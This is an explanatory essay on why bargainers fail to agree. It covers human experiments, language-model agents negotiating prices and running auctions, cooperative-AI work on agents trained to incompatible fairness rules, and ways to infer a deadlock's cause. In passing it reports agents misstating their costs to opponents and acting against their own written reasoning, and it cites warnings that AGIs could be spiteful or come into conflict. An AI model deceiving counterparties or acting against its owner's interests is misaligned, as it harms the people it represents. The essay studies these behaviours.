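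The evidence that most failures came from mistimed acceptances is weak. In Paris and Tokyo, pairs made fewer deals in the final 30 seconds than in any earlier half-minute, and the average deal took two and a half minutes. In Aberdeen, most of the players who failed to reach a deal had stopped making proposals well before the end.

A deadline can still turn a slow agreement into a deadlock. In Virginia, where players could make repeated offers with no deadline, every pair eventually agreed. But those players mostly shared one standard of fairness, and nobody has shown that the farmers in Paris would have settled given another hour.

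### Comparing the rates

The table brings together bargains in which both sides knew the money at stake and could rely on the deal.

| Experiment | How players bargained | Sample and practice | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slonim and Roth, 60 crowns | One offer | 24 pairs per round, 10 rounds | 17% |
| Slonim and Roth, 1,500 crowns | One offer | 25 pairs per round, 10 rounds | 9% |
| Cameron, 5,000 rupiah | One offer | 26 responders, second round | 31% |
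| Cameron, 200,000 rupiah | One offer | 29 responders, second round | 10% |
| Andersen and colleagues, a year's income | One offer, nudged to be low | 24 responders, one round | 4% |
| Huang and colleagues | One offer | Last 10 of 30 rounds | 12% |
| Quek, costs known | One demand in each stage | About 90 games, 5 rounds | 17% |
| Anbarci and Feltovich | Both name demands at once | Students in Aberdeen | 38% |
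| Anbarci and Feltovich | Proposals for two minutes | Students in Aberdeen | 20% |
| Roth's lottery games | Messages until a deadline | Several experiments | 10–20% |
| Gächter and Riedl | Proposals and messages for 15 minutes | 45 pairs, one bargain | 16% |
| Navarro and Veszteg, identical positions | Proposals and chat for five minutes | 105 pairs, first round | 3% |
| Navarro and Veszteg, equal pay costs one side | Proposals and chat for five minutes | 105 pairs per round, four rounds | 21–23% |

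These experiments can be compared only loosely because their designs differ. A refused offer ends an ultimatum game, while a farmer in the Paris experiment could refuse ten offers and still make a deal. When players failed to agree, they got nothing in some games, but in others the stronger player still got most of what a deal would have paid. Andersen and colleagues also encouraged players to make the kind of offer that people refuse.

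Differences within an experiment are more informative, because the subjects and most of the rules were the same. In Slonim and Roth's experiment, the refusal rate fell by about half when the sum was 25 times as large. In Aberdeen, the failure rate also fell by about half when players could exchange proposals. In Paris and Tokyo, the same people who nearly always agreed when their positions were equal failed to agree about one time in five when their positions were unequal and equal pay would have cost the stronger side money.

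High stakes discourage people from refusing bad offers, and a chance to revise demands helps those who have to guess what a stranger will ask for. Disputes over which standard applies seem more likely to persist. But the farmers earned only about one euro per round, so a player who held out for equality often gave up only a few cents. The Vienna students, who had earned their claims, bargained only once. We don't know whether people would still press such claims over fifty rounds or with a month's wages at stake.

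### Putting everything into one experiment

A decisive experiment would combine long practice, high stakes, free talk and unequal claims. Players could earn their claims through work, and the experimenter could set the total so that an equal split was far from a split in proportion to work. Pairs would bargain for fifty rounds, changing partners and talking as much as they liked. Other groups would play the same game with small sums, without messages or with equal claims, to show which condition affected disagreement.

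An experimenter would need about 250 independent bargains in each condition, several times as many as in Vienna, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 16% to 8%. Paying for one randomly chosen round would make the experiment cheaper, but each round would then have only a 2% chance of being paid. High stakes also raise an ethical problem. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games* questions whether researchers should give poor villagers the chance to earn a month's or a year's income, then nudge them towards offers that make them more likely to lose it.

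If failures to agree almost disappeared by the last ten rounds, the baseline rate would look like the result of inexperience. But it would be hard to keep calling these failures mistakes if they levelled off at 10% or more when people could talk freely and had months of income at stake.

Even if disagreement fell to zero, players might have learned to bargain, or they might simply have settled on a local custom after fifty rounds with the same people. The experimenter could test this by running several separate groups, then pairing players from a group that had come to favour equal shares with players from one that had come to reward work. If these pairs agreed as easily as before, the players had learned to bargain, but if failures returned to their original level, they had only learned what to expect from their own group.

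## How AI agents bargain when both sides know the payoffs

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on a vast amount of human writing and then trained further by its developer. When it negotiates for somebody, it also follows written instructions, called a prompt. It has no income to lose, but its training text describes many people who refused insulting offers. It is therefore unclear whether two such agents would fail to agree as often as people do.

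Some people already let AI agents bargain for them. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) mentions a market that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which Claude agents acting for about seventy employees closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. To find out how many profitable deals agents miss, an experimenter has to set the agents' valuations and control who knows them, as Erdogan and colleagues did in their own experiments.

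### Ten models with instructions to be selfish

The experiment used ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. A seller and a buyer, both running on the same model, took turns proposing a price for one item, and both knew the seller's cost and the buyer's value. They shared a limit of two, four or six messages, and the last message could only accept or reject. Each model played 30 bargains at each limit, with the seller starting once and the buyer starting once for each of 15 cost-value pairs. Every pair allowed a price that was profitable for both sides.

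The prompt told each agent to maximise its own expected payoff and offered "no additional reward for agreement, equality, fairness, or the other agent's payoff". In one version, the agents learned only that a profitable price existed, and in another they saw the exact cost and value.

Erdogan and colleagues score each deal by how equally it divides the gain. If one side gets a share x, the score is 4x(1 − x), which is 1 for an equal split, 0.84 for 70–30 and 0.15 for 96–4. The table shows the two cases for which they report agreement rates.

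| | Agreement, figures hidden | Agreement, figures known | Score of deals, figures hidden | Score of deals, figures known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, four messages | 70% | 93% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | 80% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.17 |

Showing the agents both figures cut failures from nine to two for GPT-5.1 and from six to none for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol must also have agreed in all 30 of its six-message bargains with known figures, because its average score was 0.83 whether or not failures counted as zero. These results fit the rationalist account better than most of the human evidence does. But 30 bargains without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%, the low end of the range in Roth's lottery games.

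The agents' information was also not quite complete. Each agent saw both figures but was not told that the other saw them too, or what instructions the other had. Roth and Murnighan's players disagreed more often when they lacked this kind of common knowledge, so the agents might have agreed even more often with it.

Standard theory predicts these unequal deals. The agent that starts also makes the last offer, on the first, third or fifth message, and waiting doesn't reduce the payoffs. If both agents care only about their own payoffs and know each other's, the starter can hold out until its last offer and take almost all of the gain. Grok 4.7 came close to this even with six messages. Its sellers got 98.7% of the gain when they started and 17.4% when the buyer started.

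Other models moved away from the prediction when they had more messages to exchange. When both sides knew the payoffs, GPT-6 Sol's deals scored 0.06 on average with two messages and 0.83 with six, and Claude Opus 5.5's scored 0.24 and 0.92. In theory, the four extra messages should have made no difference. These models may have favoured an equal split despite their instructions, or, like many people, they may not have looked ahead to the last offer. Erdogan and colleagues ran all the models at a low reasoning setting, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

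GPT-5.1 seems not to have taken the advantage of the last offer into account until late in the bargain. In 17 of its 30 six-message bargains with known figures, the starter used the fifth message to make a final offer, and in 13 of those it asked for more than it had before. With hidden figures, the starter made five final offers and asked for more in two of them.

Erdogan and colleagues break down only a combined score by size of surplus, not the rate of disagreement. The score counts a failure as zero, so a lower score can mean more failures or less equal deals. When the surplus was large, knowing the figures lowered the score for all four OpenAI models at every message limit, and for Grok 4.7, but raised it for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok's lower score with six messages cannot reflect more failures, since all of its bargains ended in a deal. In Valencia, people who knew the figures agreed less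 often on items with a large surplus.

More information could also reduce the total gain without causing a deadlock. In another game, two agents exchanged goods they valued differently. Knowing the other side's exact values, rather than only which good it preferred, lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum and raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. GPT-6 Sol used the extra detail partly to make counteroffers that increased its own gain by less than they reduced the other agent's.

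### Bids that fall short of the asking price

The auctions produced more failures. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time, with no chance to revise it. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices, but only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. In one version, the agents knew the rankings of the buyers' values and the sellers' costs. In the other, they all saw every exact value and cost, and were told in the prompt that everyone saw them.

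| Share of the maximum gain achieved | Rankings known | Exact figures known |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Nine of the ten models did worse when they knew the exact figures. For all ten, the auction still matched buyers and sellers whose trades could have produced over 99% of the available gain. But sellers asked for more and most buyers bid less, so many profitable pairs did not trade. The losses were greatest where even the least profitable worthwhile trade had a large surplus.

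These failures look like those in the Nash demand game, although Erdogan and colleagues do not make the comparison. If a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 20, a trade is worth 60 in total. A buyer who bids 40 is in effect demanding a gain of 40, and a seller who asks for 60 is also demanding 40. Their demands add up to 80, so they don't trade. In general, the bid reaches the asking price exactly when the two demands add up to no more than the total, as in the demand game. The only difference is that the midpoint rule divides anything left over equally.

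When the seller's cost is 20 and the buyer's value is 80, any price from 20 to 80 can be an equilibrium if both sides expect it. The two may expect different prices, however. A buyer who expects the seller to ask for 25 does best to bid 25, and a seller who expects a bid of 75 does best to ask for 75. If both act on these hopeful guesses, they miss a trade worth 60. Exact figures make such guesses more tempting because each side can see the worst price the other could accept without a loss. A seller who knows only the rankings can't tell whether any buyer values the item at more than her cost, so she has no basis for guessing that a buyer will meet a high asking price.

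The comparison is exact only for one buyer and one seller. With three buyers and three sellers, an agent also has to compete with others on its own side, and each pair may have a different middle price, so it is less clear which price stands out. The models played each auction only once, so their incompatible prices could have come from miscalculation as easily as from sensible guesses that happened to clash.

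Still, Grok 4.7 always reached a deal in the bargaining game, where it had six messages and knew the figures, but it lost more than a third of the possible gain when it had to name a price once. In Aberdeen, people also failed to reach a deal about twice as often when they named their demands once as when they could exchange proposals.

### Small offers and the effect of instructions

With only two messages, the bargaining game is an ultimatum game. When GPT-5.1 agents knew the figures and reached a deal, the seller got on average 97.3% of the gain if it made the offer and 0.4% if it received one. Deals between GPT-6 Luna agents scored 0.02 on average, about the same as a 99.5–0.5 split. These averages leave out refused offers, but the responders who accepted took shares that most people turn down.

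The prompt may explain much of this, since it stated that fairness earned the agents nothing. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reviews several earlier studies which found that language models refused low offers, as people do, unless prompted to act as purely rational maximisers. The effect varied with the model and the wording. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites Mouri Zadeh Khaki and Choi, who found that models violated fairness norms more often when prompts pushed them aggressively to maximise rewards.

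Some models accept low offers without such instructions. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025), Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, played ultimatum games over sums from 2 to 10, each 100 times. It accepted almost any positive offer as a responder, and as a proposer it offered 46–48% of the sum on average in the versions that gave the players a gender. Two agents like this would hardly ever deadlock in an ultimatum game, because each offers nearly half and would accept far less.

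Corazzini and colleagues estimate Gemma's envy parameter, the α in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, at 0.454. That seems too high for a responder that accepts every offer, since a player who accepts 1 out of 10 has an α of at most 0.125. The smallest sums may have raised the estimate, because even a player with a fairly high α can accept 1 out of 3.

Newer models vary more. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games in which the models had full knowledge of the rules and earlier moves. Anthropic's models offered 40–50% in the ultimatum game and demanded 32–41% in the Nash demand game. OpenAI's newest models offered less and demanded more. When 16 of the models played each other, average demands mostly fell between 32% and 51%, so two models' average demands would usually add up to no more than the total.

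Averages can hide failures, though, because a model that demands 40 on average may sometimes demand 60. Affonso also tested the most advanced models only against fixed strategies and ran each pairing once. A model's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating the other, did not predict how much it demanded in bargaining. A buyer of AI agents therefore can't assume that a generally cooperative model will make modest demands.

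Bargainers can also achieve similar total gains while behaving differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people and language models in the same bargaining game and found that people made strategic concessions out of a sense of fairness, while the models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers.

The evidence lacks a large experiment that compares how often current models refuse offers in the same ultimatum game under different instructions. Erdogan and colleagues used the same selfish instructions throughout, and Affonso planned to vary the models' goals but did not do so at scale. For now, the claim that instructions turn refusals into acceptances rests mainly on the earlier studies that Albayaydh and Zhao summarise.

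### Agents trained to follow different rules

In all of the bargains described in detail so far between Erdogan and colleagues' agents, a model bargained with a copy of itself. Agents that two firms develop separately may follow different rules. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, argued that such agents could deadlock even if each was trained to be cooperative. They illustrated this with a game in which two players choose B or S at the same time. The table shows the first player's payoff, then the second's.

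| | Second player chooses B | Second player chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players want to match, but the first prefers B, which gives them 4 and 1, and the second prefers S, which gives them 2 each. A developer could train an agent to maximise a welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how good they are for the players together. A utilitarian function adds the payoffs, so it ranks B higher, with a total of 5 instead of 4. An egalitarian function uses only the lower payoff, so it ranks S higher, with 2 instead of 1. Nash's function multiplies the payoffs, which gives 4 for both B and S. It ranks choosing between them with a coin toss that both players can see higher, because the average payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5.

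None of these rules favours a player because of who that player is. But if one firm trains a utilitarian agent and another trains an egalitarian one, the agents choose B and S every round and earn nothing, even though both know all the payoffs. If the payoffs were (3, 2) and (2, 3) instead, a fair coin toss would satisfy every impartial rule. The deadlock comes from the asymmetry in the payoffs, as disagreement did in Roth's lottery games with unequal prizes.

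To test the argument, Stastny and colleagues trained simple agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Some agents maximised a welfare function that the programmers chose. Others had no explicit rule and learned by anticipating how their partner would learn. When these rule-free agents came from separate training runs, they still cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious cooperative outcome. In the game above, however, different runs settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs often failed when paired, so developers can create incompatible agents without choosing incompatible rules.

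Stastny and colleagues also tested a more complicated game in which two agents collect coins on a grid. Sharing certain coins produces the highest total payoff but benefits one agent more, and the other can even things out by sometimes taking a coin for itself. On a scale where 1 is the best result under one of the rules and 0 is failure to cooperate, two utilitarian agents scored 0.82, while a utilitarian agent paired with an inequality-averse one scored 0.12. The utilitarian agent could mistake an attempt to even things out for cheating and retaliate.

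When the agents swapped rules, the pair scored 0.92, probably because the agent that gained more from sharing was now the one averse to inequality, so neither agent claimed more than the other would allow. Like people who hold different principles of fairness, agents with incompatible rules have the most trouble agreeing when each agent's rule favours that agent.

The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive agent, Stastny and colleagues' term for an agent that can follow more than one rule. When its partner behaves unexpectedly, the agent first checks whether the partner is following another acceptable rule. If so, it chooses again among its own rules. It punishes only behaviour that fits no acceptable rule. In the coin game, replacing the second agent with one that could follow either rule raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69.

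Suppose both agents in the B-or-S game accept either rule and choose between them at random, choosing again after each mismatch. They match half the time, so they lose one round on average before they coordinate. If each instead chooses the rule that favours it 80% of the time, they match only 32% of the time and lose about two rounds on average.

But a rigid agent can exploit a flexible one. A rigid egalitarian agent paired with a flexible agent always ends up with S, because only the flexible agent changes. Each developer may therefore prefer to build a rigid agent and hope that the other builds a flexible one, just as Schelling's bargainers try to be first with a firm demand. If both developers build rigid agents, the option of making them norm-adaptive does not prevent deadlock.

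These were small programs trained for particular games, so their failures don't establish that language models follow incompatible rules. Affonso's ultimatum offers cannot settle the question either, because most rules of fairness lead to equal shares when two players have equal claims to the money. A better test would use unequal prizes or unequal contributions, where the rules lead to different splits.

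Erdogan and colleagues tested all six pairings of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3, with each model in both roles. When the surplus was small, seeing the exact figures raised every pair's combined bargaining score by 8 to 78 points out of 100. When the surplus was large, the three pairs that included GPT-5.1 lost 13 to 28 points, while the others gained slightly. In the auctions, all six pairs lost 5 to 15 percentage points of the possible gain.

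The effects of disclosure therefore do not require both agents to be the same model. These comparisons show how information affects mixed pairs, but not whether mixed pairs fail to agree more often than matched ones. Testing the argument about incompatible rules would require comparing mixed and matched pairs with the same figures and the same information.

### Reading a model's refusal

A language model that refuses an offer worth more to it than no deal may be imitating people rather than taking offence. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models tested refused more ultimatum offers after the experimenters steered them towards sadness or disgust, as people do when they feel those emotions. The paper suggests that this may be because the ultimatum game and its emotional effects are well represented in the models' training data. A model trained on thousands of accounts of people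 rejecting low offers may reproduce the pattern without any lasting preference for equality.

Developers can also change how often a model reaches a deal. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained two versions of the open model Qwen3 to bargain when neither side knew the other's limit. Training on examples of negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Subsequent reinforcement learning restored the rate of deals but reduced some of the gain in share. A model's reluctance to settle can therefore come from its training examples.

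Some apparent bargaining failures are software errors. In tests where the agents' values were private, Albayaydh and Zhao first recorded many failures when agents negotiated in free conversation. When they checked the transcripts, they found that the program reading the messages had missed agreements. About 97% of those negotiations had succeeded.

Models also make plain mistakes. When Claude Sonnet 5 agents knew their own value or cost but not the other side's exact figure, they tried to accept a loss-making price in 13 of 180 negotiations. In 11 of those cases, the agent had written in its reasoning that it should refuse. In one, a buyer who valued the item at 41.4 accepted a price of 55, despite writing in its accompanying reasoning that it would lose money. A safeguard blocked the trade, so the negotiation ended without a deal, even though a profitable one was possible and both agents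 had publicly agreed to a price.

A bargain between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller is harder to interpret. The item cost the seller 22.4 and was worth 26.6 to the buyer, and neither knew the other's figure. When the buyer offered 25, the seller replied that this was below its cost, although in its private reasoning for that message it had calculated a profit of 2.6 and favoured holding out for more. The buyer then made a final offer of 26. The seller could no longer gain by bluffing, but it again said the price was below its cost and gave up a profit of 3.6. Hidden information explains why the seller bluffed at first, but not why it refused the final offer. The prompt for each message included the public conversation but not the agent's earlier reasoning, so the seller may have mistaken its earlier false claim for the truth.

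## What a deadlock between AI agents shows about its cause

Suppose two AI agents end their talks without a deal, and the records show that several deals would have left both better off. An observer who knows Fearon's list of causes may conclude that one of the agents must have been hiding something, because they could divide the stakes and a court would have enforced any agreement.

This is diagnosis by elimination, which is sound only if Fearon's list includes every possible cause. The human experiments give several reasons to doubt that it does. The list is too short even for agents that reason perfectly, so it would still be incomplete if, as a defender could argue, people are emotional and confused and capable AI agents will behave more like the bargainers in the theory.

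### Rational agents that still fight

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examine conflict between AGIs, future AI systems with general abilities comparable to a person's. They assume that each system maximises its expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes by its own standard. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay from the series, they add miscoordination to Fearon's list.

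Their argument depends on the difference between a peaceful equilibrium existing and agents reaching it. If agents have no secrets, can promise to cooperate on condition that the other does, and can draw lots together, at least one equilibrium wastes nothing. So if every equilibrium involves conflict, one of Fearon's obstacles must be present. But an agent can reason perfectly and still not know what the other will do. Even after disclosing every private fact about payoffs, two agents may therefore bind themselves to incompatible demands, as Schelling's bargainers did when their letters crossed.

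Clifton and colleagues also consider preferences, such as spite, that make agents less averse to conflict. They warn that developers might produce spiteful systems by selecting those that do best relative to their opponents. In our example, two agents that cared only about the gap between them would gain nothing from choosing a 70–30 split over fighting, because A is ahead by 40 either way. Any deal that one of them preferred to fighting would be worse than fighting for the other. Yet fighting would leave each agent's owner 10 points worse off than the 70–30 split.

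Clifton and colleagues believe their full list covers all but a few implausible cases, though they argue for this only informally. The list also applies only to agents that maximise expected utility. A language model can miscalculate or lose track of the negotiation, as the Claude Sonnet 5 seller may have done when it gave up a profit by repeating its bluff.

### Finding a secret proves little

An observer who looks for private information will usually find some. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts. The buyer always knew more about demand for the product than the seller did, yet 98.9% of the negotiations ended in agreement. Private information was therefore present in all of the roughly 9,700 deals as well as in the hundred or so failures.

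Private information may still have caused some of the negotiations to fail, because they might have succeeded if the seller had known what the buyer knew. To find out, we have to compare similar bargains with and without private information.

### How many wars needed the missing enforcement

Quek's experiment allows such a comparison because he randomly assigned students to games with or without enforcement. War ended 59% of the games without enforcement and 20% of those with it. If 100 games were played without enforcement, 59 would end in war. If the computer had enforced A's demands in those same 100 games, about 20 would have ended in war. At most 20 of the original 59 wars would therefore still have happened, so enforcement would have prevented at least 39 of them, or 66%.

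Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general rule. They define the probability of necessity, PN, as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both did occur. Let P₁ be the rate of failure when the cause is present and P₀ the rate when it is absent. If nothing else differs systematically between the two groups,

(P₁ − P₀)/P₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(P₁, 1 − P₀)/P₁

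with a lower limit of 0 if P₀ is greater than P₁. Quek's rates give limits of 66% and 100%.

The upper limit is 100% because the 20 wars with enforcement might all have occurred in games that would have been peaceful without it. Enforcement would then have prevented all 59 of the original wars and caused 20 new ones. It could cause wars because A, unable to raise its demand later, has to ask for everything at the start. Some players in B's position may fight over a demand of 7 when they would have accepted a modest opening demand and a later increase.

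The figure is exactly 66% only if enforcement never causes a war. Tian and Pearl call this kind of assumption monotonicity, and *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) cautions that it may not hold in practice. The rates are also estimates from 173 games with enforcement and 174 without. If we treat the games as independent, the lower limit could be anywhere from about 53% to 75% because of sampling error alone.

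According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held a party responsible for a harm if exposure more than doubled the risk. When exposure doubles the risk, the probability that the harm would not have happened without it is at least 50%, so this rule fits the legal standard of "more probable than not". In Quek's experiment, removing enforcement nearly tripled the risk of war. If all we know about a war is that it came from his games without enforcement, we can say it probably would not have happened with enforcement.

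However, a war can have more than one necessary cause. The same war might have depended on both the lack of enforcement and player B's resentment of A's demand, so that removing either would have prevented it. The shares for different causes can therefore add up to more than 100%, and other causes can account for more than 34% of wars even if the share for enforcement is 66%.

### Equal rates and opposite effects

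War ended 39% of Quek's games when players did not know each other's costs and 40% when they did. Given these rates, the formula puts the share of wars caused by private information anywhere from 0 to 100%. Hiding the costs may have made no difference to any game, or it may have caused wars in some games and prevented about as many in others. In the second case, an observer who always concluded that private information had not caused the war would often be wrong.

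The experiment in Valencia, where buyers and sellers bargained over several items, suggests that hiding information makes some bargains more likely to fail and others less likely. On items with a surplus of 8 or less, 43% of bargains failed when players knew only their own figures and 19% when they knew everything. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 56% of the failures with hidden figures would not have happened with known figures. On items with a surplus above 15, 9% of bargains failed with hidden figures and 21% with known figures, so the lower limit on that share is 0. For all items together, the rates were 24% and 18%, which gives a lower limit of 25%.

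Knowing the size of the surplus therefore more than doubles the lower limit when bargainers fail to divide a small surplus. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops the related idea that partial knowledge of how causes are connected can narrow the limits. For a deadlock between AI agents, this means looking at comparable bargains before the average of all bargains.

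### A baseline from the same agents

A game similar to Quek's can give a figure very different from his 66%. In the experiment by Abbink and colleagues, 56.6% of games ended in an early fight when the rising player could not commit to its second offer, compared with 44.3% when it could. The same calculation gives a lower limit of 22%. The students in Nanjing often fought for other reasons, so the missing commitment made less difference.

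Using the wrong baseline can reverse our conclusion about why AI agents deadlock. Suppose two agents fail to agree in 12% of bargains when their figures are hidden. If people with complete information also fail 12% of the time, comparing the agents with them would give us no evidence that hiding the figures mattered. But if the same agents fail only 1% of the time when they know everything, at least 11 in every 12 of their failures with hidden figures would not have happened with complete information.

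The baseline has to come from the same models because models differ so much. In a test of 13 models on identical bargains, GPT-4o-mini closed 52% of the deals that could have profited both sides, while each of the others closed more than 93%. The prompt matters too, since Liang and Xu found that the level of patience it assigned to an agent was the strongest single influence on how the agents divided the gains. Their agents also took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, compared with 1.25 in theory. A two-round limit could therefore turn many slow agreements into deadlocks, unless the agents adjusted to it.

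Erdogan and colleagues made a suitable comparison by keeping the models, instructions and rules the same and changing only what the agents knew. But 30 bargains are too few to measure a low failure rate. An experimenter needs about 300 bargains without a failure to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 1%.

An experimenter can rerun a bargain between AI agents from the same point by giving the language models the original prompt and messages, whereas human subjects would remember the earlier attempt. If a particular bargain fails in 95 of 100 reruns with hidden figures and in 5 of 100 with known ones, at least 90 of the 95 failures would not have happened if the figures had been known. The experimenter has to save the exact model version, settings and instructions, since a developer may later change or withdraw the model.

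### Telling an agent what it did not know

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with a benchmark they call TERMS-Bench. Each model negotiated a price 1,800 times against a computer program whose price limit, urgency and bargaining style were hidden. In a third of the negotiations no price could suit both sides, so a good negotiator would leave without a deal.

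Zhang and colleagues wrote the opponent themselves, so they could calculate how much a nearly ideal negotiator would earn against it. To find out why the models earned less, they gave a model the best possible estimate of the hidden facts in each round of one version, and the facts themselves in another. If the estimate raises the model's earnings, the model was drawing poor conclusions from the opponent's behaviour. If the facts raise them further, the remaining uncertainty was also reducing its earnings. They attribute any loss that is left to control, meaning that the model does not act well on what it knows.

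For GPT-4o-mini, control accounted for 98% of the loss, and disclosure recovered almost none of the lost profit. Someone diagnosing by elimination would still have blamed private information for the missed deals and recommended disclosure, because the model's opponent had secrets in every bargain. For Grok 4.20, uncertainty accounted for 82% of the loss, so disclosure would have helped a great deal, mainly through better prices, since Grok already closed 99% of the possible deals. The 98% and 82% are shares of lost profit, which includes both missed deals and poor prices, so they are not shares of the deadlocks.

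Zhang and colleagues also show why an observer should look beyond the deal rate. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, a ByteDance model, closed 99.9% of the possible deals but captured only 52% of the available gain, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 4.6, which closed 99.3%. A high deal rate can even be a sign of poor judgement. The weakest group of models in Liang and Xu's experiment accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. An agent that refuses a contract that would lose its owner money lowers the deal rate but serves its owner better.

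TERMS-Bench can distinguish a lack of information from poor use of it, but its opponent follows fixed rules, so it cannot reveal failures that arise when two agents each misjudge what the other will demand.

### What a transcript can reveal

A transcript contains more evidence about the cause of a deadlock than the deadlock alone does. Each possible cause would produce a typical pattern in the transcript, but something else could usually produce the same pattern.

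| Explanation | Likely trace | What else could leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | An agent misstates its limit, and the other does not believe it | Agents also bluff in bargains that succeed |
| Commitment problem | An agent asks for guarantees or refuses to wait for payment | Distrust is a polite excuse for rejecting a price |
| Dislike of unequal terms | An agent rejects a profitable offer and calls it unfair | An agent that wants more has reason to write the same thing |
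| Competing focal splits | Each agent keeps returning to a different simple division | Round numbers are convenient opening demands |
| Conflicting entitlements | The agents appeal to effort, past practice or a rule | The models' training text contains many such arguments |
| Strategic commitment | An agent declares early that it cannot move | A real limit and an empty bluff look the same |
| Mistake | An agent gets a sum wrong or acts against its own reasoning | The written reasoning may not have guided the action |

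Many of these traces are reasons the agents give. Messages to an opponent are weak evidence because an agent can use them to get a better price. Private reasoning deserves more weight because it isn't written to persuade an opponent, but it may not match what the agent does. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 buyers and sellers accepted prices that lost them money after writing that they should refuse.

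An agent's message may have little to do with the decision it accompanies. In TERMS-Bench, the opponent was a program that chose its price first, and a language model then wrote a message to go with it. Anyone looking in those messages for the reason behind the price would be reading text that had no influence on it. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested also had to state their beliefs about the opponent in each round. Grok 4.20 stated the most accurate beliefs overall but earned only middling profits, so even an accurate stated belief may contribute little to an agent's choices.

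The best way to check the reason an agent gives is to change the fact it mentions. If an agent writes that it refused 30 because its owner had a better offer elsewhere, we can remove the better offer and run the bargain again. If the agent still refuses 30 every time, that reason does not explain the refusal.

### One refusal with three explanations

Suppose agents for two firms, A and B, bargain over our prize of 100, and A gets 60 and B gets 20 if they fail to agree. A offers a 70–30 split. B writes that 30 is unfair and asks for 36. A makes 30 its final offer, B refuses, and the talks end. A 64–36 split would have paid both firms more than they got.

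B may resent terms that A imposes. Suppose B puts a weight of α = 0.5 on how far it is behind A, but only when A has chosen the terms. A's offer of 30 is then worth 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10 to B, less than the 20 it gets without a deal. B would have accepted an offer of 36, which is worth 36 − 0.5 × 28 = 22.

Private information could also explain the same messages. B's firm may have just received an offer of 32 from someone else, which A has no information about. A predicts that B will accept anything above 20, but B does better by refusing 30.

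Or the firms may have made incompatible commitments. Before the talks, A's firm forbade its agent to offer more than 30 and B's firm forbade its agent to accept less than 35, each hoping the other would be flexible. B refuses A's offer even though it has no other offer and does not mind inequality.

The observer can tell these explanations apart by rerunning the bargain and changing one thing each time. The table shows how B would respond to a 70–30 split in each rerun.

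| Why B refused | A random device proposes the split | B has no other offer | B has no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resents A's terms | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Has a hidden offer of 32 | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| Is bound to a minimum of 35 | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

The observer could also read B's instructions and its firm's records, but finding a minimum or another offer would not prove that it mattered. Suppose B had both a minimum of 35 and another offer of 32. B would refuse 30 unless the observer removed both, so each would seem irrelevant when tested alone. The observer therefore needs to test suspected causes together as well as separately.

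A language model may also respond to the change in wording rather than the change in the situation, so the observer should repeat each test with several wordings. The observer should also compare acceptance rates, because a single acceptance could be chance. A rationalist could still call B's resentment another kind of secret, but disclosing facts about money would not remove the resentment.

### Why start with Fearon's list?

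Testing the rationalist mechanisms first makes practical sense because people already know how to remedy them. If hidden figures caused the deadlock, a mediator can disclose them, and if distrust caused it, a third party can hold the payment until both sides have done what they agreed to do. Clifton and colleagues suggest that AI agents could also let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only the information needed to reach a deal.

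Developers can also tell agents to maximise their own payoffs, as Erdogan and colleagues did, which makes pride and fairness less likely explanations for deadlock. In their four-message bargains, GPT-5.1 failed nine times out of 30 when the figures were hidden and twice when they were known. By this comparison, at least 78% of the failures with hidden figures happened because the figures were hidden. The sample is small, but an observer who blamed private information for one of those failures would probably have been right.

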